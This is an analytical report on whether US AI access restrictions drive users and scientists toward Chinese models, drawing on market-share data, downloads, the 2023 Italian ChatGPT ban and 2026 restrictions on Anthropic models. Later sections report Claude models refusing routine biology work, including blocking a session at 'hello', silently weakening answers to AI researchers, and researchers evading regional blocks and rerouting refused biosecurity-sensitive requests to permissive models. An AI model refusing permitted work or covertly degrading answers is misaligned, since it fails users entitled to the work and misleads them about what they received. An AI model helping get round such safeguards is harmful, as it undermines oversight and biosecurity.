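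Belarus and Russia are much richer than Ethiopia, so poverty may add less than 10 points there, which would raise the ceiling a little. Any other differences between the blocked and open countries would lower it.

DeepSeek's share in Iran is less than half its share in Belarus, although OpenAI and Google exclude both countries. Iranians may be better at getting around the block, having used VPNs for years to get past their own government's filters, or the limited data may be misleading. DeepSeek's share ranges from 23% to 56% across countries under much the same block, so the block alone doesn't determine how popular DeepSeek becomes.

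Venezuela, which OpenAI doesn't serve but Google does, isn't in the top ten. That would make sense if blocks matter mainly in countries that more than one American company refuses to serve. But Microsoft seems to have little data on Venezuela, since its figure for overall AI use there is the same as the one for Guyana and Suriname.

### People who go without

DeepSeek's market share can also rise without anyone switching to it. Suppose a country has 100 AI users, 10 on DeepSeek and 90 on American services. If the American services are blocked and 80 of their users stop using AI altogether, DeepSeek's share rises from 10% to 50%, because its 10 users are now half of the 20 who remain.

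Something like this may have happened in Belarus and Cuba. In late 2025, only 8.4% of working-age people in Belarus used AI, compared with 22.4% in neighbouring Lithuania, and 6.1% did in Cuba, compared with 22.7% in the Dominican Republic. Multiplying Belarus's 8.4% by DeepSeek's 56% share gives about 4.7 DeepSeek users per 100 working-age people. In the United States, where 28.3% use AI, a 5% share would give 1.4. DeepSeek's share is about eleven times as large in Belarus as in the United States, but the proportion of working-age people using it is only a little over three times as large.

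Comparing Belarus with Kazakhstan gives a rough estimate of how many people switch to DeepSeek and how many go without AI. In Kazakhstan, 13.7% of working-age people use AI. If DeepSeek's share there is 10%, which is a guess, Kazakhstan has 1.4 DeepSeek users and 12.3 users of other services per 100 working-age people. Belarus has 4.7 DeepSeek users, which is 3.3 more, and 3.7 users of other services, which is 8.6 fewer. If AI use in Belarus would otherwise have matched Kazakhstan's, about 40% of the people missing from other services use DeepSeek, and the rest go without AI.

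If Kazakhstan's share were the maximum of 17%, the four would fall to about three. The number of people going without AI is probably too high, because some of them will be using workarounds that Microsoft doesn't see. Belarus may also differ from Kazakhstan in ways unrelated to OpenAI. Still, the estimate suggests that a block deprives more people of AI than it sends to DeepSeek, at least among the general public. Scientists may be less willing to give up these tools because they need them for their work.

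China's experience after January 2025 also suggests that many people there had not been using AI at all. Misra and colleagues found that the share of working-age Chinese people using AI rose from 8% to 20% within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough, while the American share stayed at around 25%. People switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek could hardly explain that increase, because switching services doesn't add to the total number of users.

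The latest figures show AI use growing quickly in the blocked countries, but no faster than in similar countries with access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that use in the first quarter of 2026 was 31% higher in Iran than in the first half of 2025, 28% higher in Belarus and 25% higher in Russia. Over the same period, it rose 30% in Turkey and 26% in Kazakhstan. The report's main text gives no new market shares for DeepSeek, so it doesn't show which services the new users chose.

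### Prices, phones and governments

DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, which Microsoft considers a reason for its popularity in Africa. ChatGPT also has a free version, so price probably matters most to heavy users and businesses that build products on a model. *China's DeepSeek chatbot expansion in Africa raises alarms* (2025), an article in the US military's Africa Command publication ADF Magazine, reports that DeepSeek charges African businesses about 94% less than ChatGPT does to process requests.

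Simons also told Criddle that Africans can't afford very expensive systems and so have to turn to Meta's Llama or Chinese models. By that reasoning, low incomes favour open-weight models, including American ones. He added that Africans were also using small models from their own continent, such as South Africa's InkubaLM.

Default chatbots on phones are another possible cause. ClickOrlando reports that in many places DeepSeek was popular where it was the default on widely available phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. A default can win users in both Ethiopia and Belarus, whether or not OpenAI serves the country. US export rules have kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones since 2019, but those rules are separate from OpenAI's country block and would remain if it were lifted.

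It is hard to tell how much the defaults matter, because Microsoft's data come mainly from desktop computers. The phone factor scales up a country's desktop total and doesn't record which chatbot people open on their phones. Someone who uses DeepSeek only on a Huawei phone may not be counted in DeepSeek's market share. Researchers would need phone data and Huawei's sales in countries such as Belarus and Kazakhstan to separate the effect of the defaults from that of the block.

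Governments in the blocked countries also limit foreign services, and Microsoft groups these limits with American restrictions when it explains DeepSeek's success. They need different remedies, since OpenAI can't lift China's own block on ChatGPT. Turkmenistan, where the state censors the internet heavily, has the highest DeepSeek share of any country that OpenAI serves. Domestic restrictions may therefore produce some of the same effect without an American block.

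Restrictions on DeepSeek in rich countries could also widen the gap with Belarus. Desmarais reports that Denmark and the Czech Republic have banned it on government agencies' devices. These bans cover few people directly, but the security warnings behind them may discourage others from using it.

ChatGPT has also become much better at Korean, which gives South Koreans another reason to prefer it. OpenAI's free GPT-3.5 model scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, while GPT-5 scored 100. South Korea is now the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions. Part of the contrast between South Korea and Belarus therefore comes from ChatGPT's success in South Korea.

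### Downloads of Chinese and American models

Download counts are more relevant to open-weight models because they track the model files themselves. Most come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads.

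Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. This was the first time China had led. But more than half of the downloads went to models that the team couldn't assign to a country, because they came from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups. Some of these groups repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. China's 1.3-point lead could easily grow or disappear, depending on whose models they repackaged. The count also includes models that generate images or recognise speech.

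*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models, about 1,500 of them, and finds a much larger lead. By March 2026, Chinese models had accumulated 1.15 billion downloads since November 2023, compared with 723 million for American models, a difference of 428 million. A year earlier, American models led by 177 million to 97 million. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total.

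Chinese models also lead as starting points for new models. Their share of new derivatives, which are fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that users publish, rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Derivatives are better evidence of real use than downloads, because someone has to adapt the model and upload the result. They still include some spam, which Lambert and Brand blame for an odd jump in Qwen's share in June 2024.

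The exact size of the download lead is uncertain because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025, and about 405 million of the 428 million downloads in the lead built up after that. The direction is much less doubtful, since derivatives and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, moved the same way.

### Why downloads do not count users

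In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request for a model's files, including one from a program. Software developers often run automatic tests that fetch a small model each time they change their code, so one developer can generate hundreds of downloads without asking the model a question. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as six other organisations combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot.

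Download counts for large models can also be misleading. Hugging Face had recorded 24.8 million downloads of DeepSeek R1 by May 2026, but the model has 671 billion weights and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so the number of people with the hardware to run it must be far smaller.

Download counts also miss some users. A university can download Qwen once and let 500 researchers use the copy, and a cloud company can serve thousands of customers from one copy. People can also get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. These omissions make the number of users look smaller, while automatic downloads make it look larger. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so downloads can't be reliably converted into users.

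Both studies classify downloads by the developer's country, which is the biggest problem for measuring the effect of a block. A download of Qwen counts as Chinese whether the user is in Tehran or Toronto, so the figures can't show whether blocked countries download more open-weight models than similar countries with access. Hugging Face could probably help answer that by publishing download totals by user location.

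### Growth where nobody is blocked

The blocked countries outside China have too few AI users to explain much of the worldwide growth in downloads, unless those users download models far more often than everyone else. Microsoft's adoption rates imply roughly 16 million AI users in Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria together, about 2% of the world's total. China has many more excluded users, but they can get Chinese models from ModelScope and other domestic sites, whose downloads these counts leave out.

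Much of the growth has probably come from people who could have used ChatGPT, as it did among the scientific papers with no link to China. DeepSeek's popularity in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where ChatGPT is available, is a smaller example. Access restrictions may add to demand in Belarus and Iran, but they can't be the reason someone in Zimbabwe prefers DeepSeek.

As with the scientific papers, exclusion from ChatGPT can't easily explain why people choose Chinese open-weight models over American ones such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Lambert and Brand compare open-weight models by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. The larger GPT-OSS model scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, in a class of even larger models, stayed below 1. American open-weight models can evidently attract many users, although Qwen dominates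 the smaller sizes where most downloads occur.

The timing again points to quality rather than exclusion, since the exclusion was in place throughout. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They moved ahead in total downloads about eight months later.

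## What happened when access was cut off suddenly

OpenAI has excluded China, Russia and Iran since ChatGPT came out, so nobody can compare how researchers there behaved before and after the block. Three sudden cut-offs allow that comparison, at least in principle. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, OpenAI shut off API access from unsupported countries in July 2024, and the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. Economists measured the effects of the Italian ban closely, but people then had hardly anything to switch to. Good substitutes existed by 2026, but the available figures for that cut-off are much cruder.

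### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block on April 28, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Italians had used ChatGPT legally before the block, and people in neighbouring countries could still use it during the block, so economists could estimate what Italians would have done without the block.

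They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because GitHub logs the time of every public action. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. For example, if output fell by 8% in Italy and by 2% in France, this method would attribute the 6-point difference to the ban.

Within three weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers' output had fallen by half. They later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and dropped the headline result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then examined all four weeks of the ban in *Beyond Code* (2025).

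| Study | GitHub users | Period compared | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | Software releases down about 50% among users with a listed organisation, no clear change among others |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output |
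| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after | Productivity down 6.4% |

The 50% figure is based on very few events. It covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Users who listed an organisation had about a 2.4% chance of releasing something on a given day, and the ban cut this to about 1.2%. Only about 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the halving comes to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days, counting at most one per person per day. The same users' total activity on GitHub didn't clearly change, and their releases didn't either from the third working day on.

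The two later studies had different results for beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest users became 15.2% less productive over the four weeks. Some of the difference may come from how the teams defined beginners, since one counted the newer half of all accounts and the other only the newest quarter. The four-week study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting block, but its weekly estimates are uneven, with overall productivity about 8% lower in the first week, 7% lower in the fourth, and no clear drop in between.

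Neither team found people moving to another model. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard were accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues don't list Microsoft's Bing Chat as an alternative, though it ran on an OpenAI model and was already available in Europe.

Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had turned to GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool. If they had, the ban should have done less harm to projects in the programming languages that Copilot supports. Productivity fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. The team sees no meaningful difference, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, but a smaller drop in the supported languages is what some use of Copilot would produce.

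There is better evidence that Italians looked for workarounds. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate for an Italy without the ban, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points above it. These points are on Google's relative scale of search popularity, which doesn't measure the share of Italians who searched. Searches also don't show whether people got around the ban, but use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9.4% as well.

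Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPN users had distorted the results by repeating the analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they assumed few people would have had a VPN. This check is less convincing because interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many programmers did get around the ban, losing ChatGPT completely would have reduced their output by more than 6.4%.

None of the three papers separates scientists from other programmers. GitHub hosts a lot of research code, but Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't distinguish research organisations' projects from those of companies or volunteers. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists may be more motivated than other workers to find workarounds, because they need to publish in English. Their detector could test this by comparing Italian preprints with French or Spanish ones. If Italian scientists obeyed the ban, signs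 of ChatGPT should have dipped in the Italian preprints in the weeks after it began. The dip might be hard to see, though, because even by August 2023 only about 12.6% of all the abstracts they studied showed signs of ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's block on programming access in July 2024

In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers in China to say that it would block API traffic from unsupported places. The block began on July 9. By that summer, Chinese companies had models to offer people who lost access. The block mattered more for research that sends a model thousands of requests than for polishing abstracts, which scientists can do in the app.

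OpenAI had never permitted developers in China to use its API, but it had enforced this rule unevenly. Lu reports in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that the ChatGPT website blocked Chinese IP addresses, while requests to the API often got through without a VPN. So OpenAI was closing a gap in an existing block, and most of the people affected already knew how to get around it. Developers told Lu that many of them connected indirectly, some through VPNs and others through services that relay requests to several models. These services generally cost less than a VPN and an OpenAI account.

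Within a day or so, Chinese companies were competing for the customers losing access to OpenAI. Baidu offered anyone who switched to its ERNIE models extra tokens to match their previous OpenAI use, TechNode (2024) reported, while Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and Zhipu, now Z.ai, offered 150 million. Zhipu's offer was enough to process about 15,000 scientific papers at roughly 10,000 tokens each. Zhipu also promised training courses, according to the South China Morning Post. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten other developers, including Moonshot, offered discounted migration services.

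These were offers of hosted access, and Baidu's ERNIE was a closed model at the time, so a laboratory that accepted Baidu's offer would have replaced one closed model with another. Even if large numbers of users had switched in July 2024, that would have shown that a block drives people to Chinese companies, but not that it drives them to open weights.

Customers could also keep the same models by changing supplier. On the day many developers learned of the block, Microsoft published instructions in Chinese for moving to the OpenAI service on its own cloud platform, Azure. Customers applied with a work email or their company's details, and those who described applying said it was fairly easy. Microsoft also kept serving eligible customers in Hong Kong, as it confirmed in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

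Some months later, Microsoft closed this route to individuals in mainland China but kept it open to businesses. Feng writes in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that local rules required the change. A scientist there would then have needed access through an employer that qualified as a business customer.

There seems to be no public count of customers who moved to Chinese models. Lu had heard few responses from customers that July, and developers on social media didn't seem convinced that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. Lu points out that companies had been putting up with VPNs, resellers and unstable connections to use OpenAI's models, which suggests they thought the Chinese ones were clearly worse. Developers and users interviewed in Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) generally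 expected little effect on the Chinese industry, but Global Times is a state newspaper and had a reason to play down the block.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how Chinese developers react to American restrictions by counting how often GitHub users copied the code of language-model projects around major US policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China, about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by only 0.012 for American ones. But the rise was largest around export controls on AI chips, which make it harder to train and run models in China. OpenAI's block stops people from using a finished model, so the response to chip controls can't show how people respond to the block. Copying a project's code also doesn't show that anyone gave up ChatGPT.

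Closed models remained common long after the block, both in the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions that Dunivin examined and among the Russian scientists interviewed in 2025. This is the best indication of how scientists responded, but the block may have moved some of them to Chinese models in the meantime. Someone could check by tracking model choice month by month in Dunivin's public list of papers. However, publication delays would make it hard to tell when researchers switched, and DeepSeek's R1, which came out only six months after the block, could also explain a switch.

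### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave a few trusted organisations the less restricted Mythos 5. On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that both models were under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

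The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method was fairly simple and also worked with other models. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response did not fit the report's findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

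Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic said it had to do this to comply with the order. The order depended on nationality, which Anthropic's ordinary checks don't establish. A US phone number, for example, doesn't show whether its owner is an American citizen. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

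Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offers another explanation in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. He thinks the government wanted to stop everyone from using the models and chose export controls as the legal means. An unnamed official says in Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, which partly supports Swire's view.

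The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 went only to American organisations that the government had approved (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

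OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, faced a similar restriction. On June 26, the company said that at the government's request it would at first offer the model only to customers the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he didn't consider the process ideal. The restriction delayed the wider launch, so nobody lost a model they had been using.

The June order probably did little immediate damage to most scientists' work. Fable 5 had been available for three days, hardly long enough to build a study on it. The order named only the two new models, so researchers could go back to Claude Opus or OpenAI's existing models. Many biologists were already getting their answers from Opus because Fable 5 declined professional biology questions. Researchers who lost Fable 5 could therefore replace it without considering an open-weight model, an option researchers in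 Iran don't have.

### How academics reacted

Academics who criticised the order talked mostly about its likely effects on others. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it was a "very blunt instrument" that would discourage people from relying on American companies, and he feared Chinese companies would then capture the market. Swire worried about banks and other critical infrastructure in allied countries, which need the best models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Neither said he had switched models himself.

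Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it disarmed the people who protect computer systems while Zhipu filled the gap with its new open-weight model, GLM-5.2 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The article appeared three days after the order, too early to know how many users had switched.

AI researchers had a separate grievance against Anthropic, which was restricting research on language models with Fable 5. At first it weakened the model's answers to these users without telling them. Nathan Lambert, whose download counts appear above, called the policy "anti-science" in a comment quoted by Fortune (2026) on June 10, two days before the government acted. Lambert works on open models and has long argued for them. Still, if AI researchers moved to open-weight models that month, Anthropic's policy may have been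 as much of a reason as the government's order.

### Did the order cause a surge to Chinese models?

Within weeks, news reports linked the American restrictions to a surge of interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an AFP report published by eNCA, takes its main figure from the request-routing service OpenRouter, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026 and DeepSeek took a clear lead.

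Most of that period came before the order. If the share had fallen steadily from the beginning of January to the end of June, it would have dropped about 20 of the 22 points by June 12 and the other 2 afterwards, with or without the order.

The three American companies' share could also have fallen without any customers leaving. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 requests in January and 200 in June. The three companies would have received 55 in January and 66 in June, while newer customers mostly chose other models. AFP doesn't give the totals, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from people switching.

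If the order caused a surge, the American share should have dropped sharply in the weeks after June 12, and it should probably have recovered a little after Fable 5 returned on July 1. AFP's comparison of January with June can't show either change. Weekly shares could, but they would be hard to interpret because two other events happened around the same time. GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order and performed nearly as well as the best American models on several benchmarks, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

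The June cut-off also lacks a comparison group. When Italy banned ChatGPT, economists could compare Italian programmers with French ones, who kept access, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone at once. If it had blocked only foreign users, economists could have compared laboratories in Toronto with those in Boston.

Price explains at least some of the move to Chinese models. AFP notes that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. In late July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 returned, Fortune (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans were adopting Chinese models because they were cheaper and increasingly efficient. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was among the companies switching to save money.

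The people who told AFP about the order's effects were in business. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a company that makes AI tools for music, had found Fable 5 so useful that he compared it to a drug, and losing it made him see open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, said that customers who might once have bought from a single provider now wanted several. Both were talking about the risk of depending on a single model. That risk could change what people buy for years without causing any jump in June, and a scientist planning a three-year project has the same reason to worry. Some European lawmakers drew a similar lesson for the whole EU, calling the American government's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

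OpenRouter's published shares don't separate scientists from other customers, so they can't show how scientists reacted. Scientific papers will eventually provide better evidence, but Dunivin's data end in June 2026, and work begun after the order could hardly have been published by then. In the first half of the year, Qwen already featured in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families. Later growth could be attributed to the order only if it exceeded the existing trend.

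## Case reports from researchers who were blocked or refused

OpenRouter's totals don't show why anyone chose a model, but two scientists, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, explained their own reasons in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a September 2026 post on bede.im. They put one research question to two Claude models and four open-weight Chinese models. Claude Opus 5.5, the newer Claude model, refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and all four Chinese models answered.

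### One question put to six models

The question came from clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Most of that DNA is usually human, so laboratories often remove the human DNA first. Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked how one removal method works and why it works best in salty conditions. The two chose the topic because little has been published about it and the answer is counterintuitive. Each model could search for and read papers, and had to write a report, which Quick graded.

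"Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does. MiMo comes from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi.

| Model | Effort | Quick's grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
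| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

DeepSeek's better report cost 5 cents, while the one from Opus 5 cost 43 times as much. Quick found the facts in every report highly accurate. The grades differed mainly because some models repeated doubtful claims from the papers they read or missed contradictions between them.

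The test doesn't show that the Chinese models are better than Claude. The pair ran Opus 5 only at high effort, where Kimi K3 equalled it and the other three scored lower. They also ran each model only once per setting, so luck may explain some of DeepSeek's 25-point rise at maximum effort, especially since that run was half a minute shorter. Constantinides was already annoyed with Claude. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers himself, and the post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from him.

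The test does show that a biologist whom Claude refuses can get a useful answer elsewhere for a few cents. The refusal wasn't due to location, since Anthropic serves Britain. The pair used hosted copies of the Chinese models through OpenRouter, so they didn't choose them to keep data on their own machines.

They could also have stayed with Anthropic by going back to Opus 5. They looked further partly because Claude's refusals are hard to predict. Constantinides says that Opus once refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Open-weight models had consistently answered his biology questions without being modified to prevent refusals. Unpredictable refusals do more harm when a model works alone for many minutes, because a refusal can interrupt a half-finished task.

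Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that set off Claude's filters to keep a backup model for the tasks it refuses, but they don't recommend giving up Claude. Usage data could easily miss this partial switching. If Claude refuses 5 of a biologist's 100 tasks and the biologist uses Kimi for those 5, Kimi accounts for only 5% of the biologist's use, even though refusals caused all of the switching. Dunivin's comparison of who chooses open weights would also have excluded a paper that named both models, because it covered only papers that named a single model family.

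### Complaints about Fable 5

Many more biologists complained about Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with stricter filters than almost any other leading model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. A day later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had the same trouble in nearly every session. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes his bug report, which describes one session where he had typed only "hello".

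Bug reports exaggerate how often a filter goes wrong, because people whose questions go through don't file reports. But independent testers also found very high refusal rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks and labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

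Other models also refuse a lot of ordinary biology. For *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, gave several models routine research tasks and requests designed to look like threats. The models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, with the Opus models refusing the most. When asked directly to do the work, the models refused legitimate research more often than the mock threats. OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5 before the model could answer. A biologist who leaves Claude for GPT may therefore run into the same problem, which makes an open-weight model more attractive than it would be if only Anthropic's models refused.

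Scientists may not notice when Fable 5 hands a question to another model. Fortune reports that users see a notice when this happens with a biology question, but the people running Agents' Last Exam found the switch recorded in a separate log, not in the answer. A laboratory that sends thousands of requests through its own software could end up with results from two models and not know which produced what. This gives scientists a reason to want a model that stays the same from start to finish, regardless of the quality of its answers.

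Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology questions on purpose. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user serious help that wasn't available anywhere else. Narrower filters would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and the broad one let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. Anthropic expected legitimate biologists to be frustrated.

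The company retrained the filter in August with advice from outside experts, and the change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the change was least useful to researchers in those fields, who had the most reason to look for another model.

They still had Opus, but it refused biology questions too. Constantinides writes that its filters were at times absurdly strict, especially before Fable came out, and have since improved, although Opus 5.5 looked like a step backwards. According to the notice he saw, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. If Anthropic keeps to that principle, biologists without vetted access will have to choose between a new Claude model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less, while open-weight models keep improving. Anthropic addresses this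 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals looser filters on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet.

Some critics think the filters were never justified. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June guest post on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist argues that outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's biosecurity tests measure real danger because the company keeps them private. The biologist also found basic mistakes in a biology benchmark that Anthropic did publish. For example, one question asks which human organ some data came from, but the genes are from a mouse. These mistakes don't prove that the private tests are flawed, and the biologist admits that those tests could be fine.

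This biologist mentions Chinese models only to say that they would soon make any restriction less effective, and doesn't report using one. The author checked the benchmark with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which normally runs on the company's closed models.

Lambert, who had called Anthropic's limits on AI research "anti-science", didn't say he was moving to a Chinese model either. Anthropic soon stopped secretly weakening those answers and openly sent such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert writes that the hidden changes damaged his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He could now test whether Fable 5 was restricting his work, and thought that was easy enough to live with. The episode made him more eager to keep open AI science going. His example is Olmo, an American model family released with its training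 data as well as its weights. A reader who works on AI models of genomes commented that they wouldn't even try Fable 5.

These people reacted to refusals by complaining, using another closed model, working on an American open model, or not using Fable 5 at all. Only Constantinides and Quick describe Chinese models as a practical replacement. They wrote three months later, when the Chinese models had improved.

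### Scientists in blocked regions who kept using Claude

Scientists in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve aren't supposed to be using Claude, so they have good reason to keep quiet about losing access, while researchers in Birmingham can complain in public. In a threat report published in September 2026, Anthropic describes five cases in which such scientists got around its regional blocks and used Claude for research that could also have helped someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and said it was not claiming that anyone had intended harm.

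The company published the cases to warn about misuse, but they also show how excluded researchers responded, first to the regional block and then to the biology filters.

| Case | What the biology filters did | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Platform serving dozens of life scientists | Blocked the sensitive requests | Claude, plus another company's model for requests that Claude refused |
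| One researcher, with thousands of messages over several weeks | Blocked the work on stronger models | Claude's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| A reseller's customer writing a grant application | Let the work through | Claude Opus 5 |
| Two research programmes on toxins | Let most of the work through | Claude |

In all five cases the researchers worked around the regional block, as did the scientists in China who polished their abstracts with ChatGPT in 2023. The block evidently didn't make these researchers give up on American models, even though good Chinese ones were free to download by 2026.

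The first case comes closest to showing that refusals caused a switch, though only for some requests. The platform's developer wanted to keep academic customers happy and knew that Claude's refusals annoyed them, so the developer set up the service so that a competitor's model handled the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models, while still using Claude for other requests.

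This may not be a switch to open weights. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model received the refused requests, or whether it answered them. The model could have been DeepSeek, or it could have been a different closed American model. The scientists may not have known which model it was either, because the platform chose for them.

In the second case, the researcher kept using Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and then Haiku 4.5, because the filters blocked the same work on Claude's stronger models. Anthropic concludes that the filters limited the help this person got to fairly clerical work. It is odd that the researcher stayed with Claude, since by May 2026 several open-weight models were very probably better than Sonnet 4 and had no regional checks to get around. Perhaps the researcher was used to Claude or didn't trust the alternatives. They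 may also have been using an open-weight model for the harder questions, which Anthropic has no way to see, so its conclusion holds for the help that came from Claude but may not cover all the help the researcher had.

The same limitation applies to all of these cases. A scientist who gave up on Claude and moved entirely to Qwen would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the records overrepresent people who kept returning to Claude. Anthropic saw the platform's rerouting only because the developer had Claude write much of the rerouting software.

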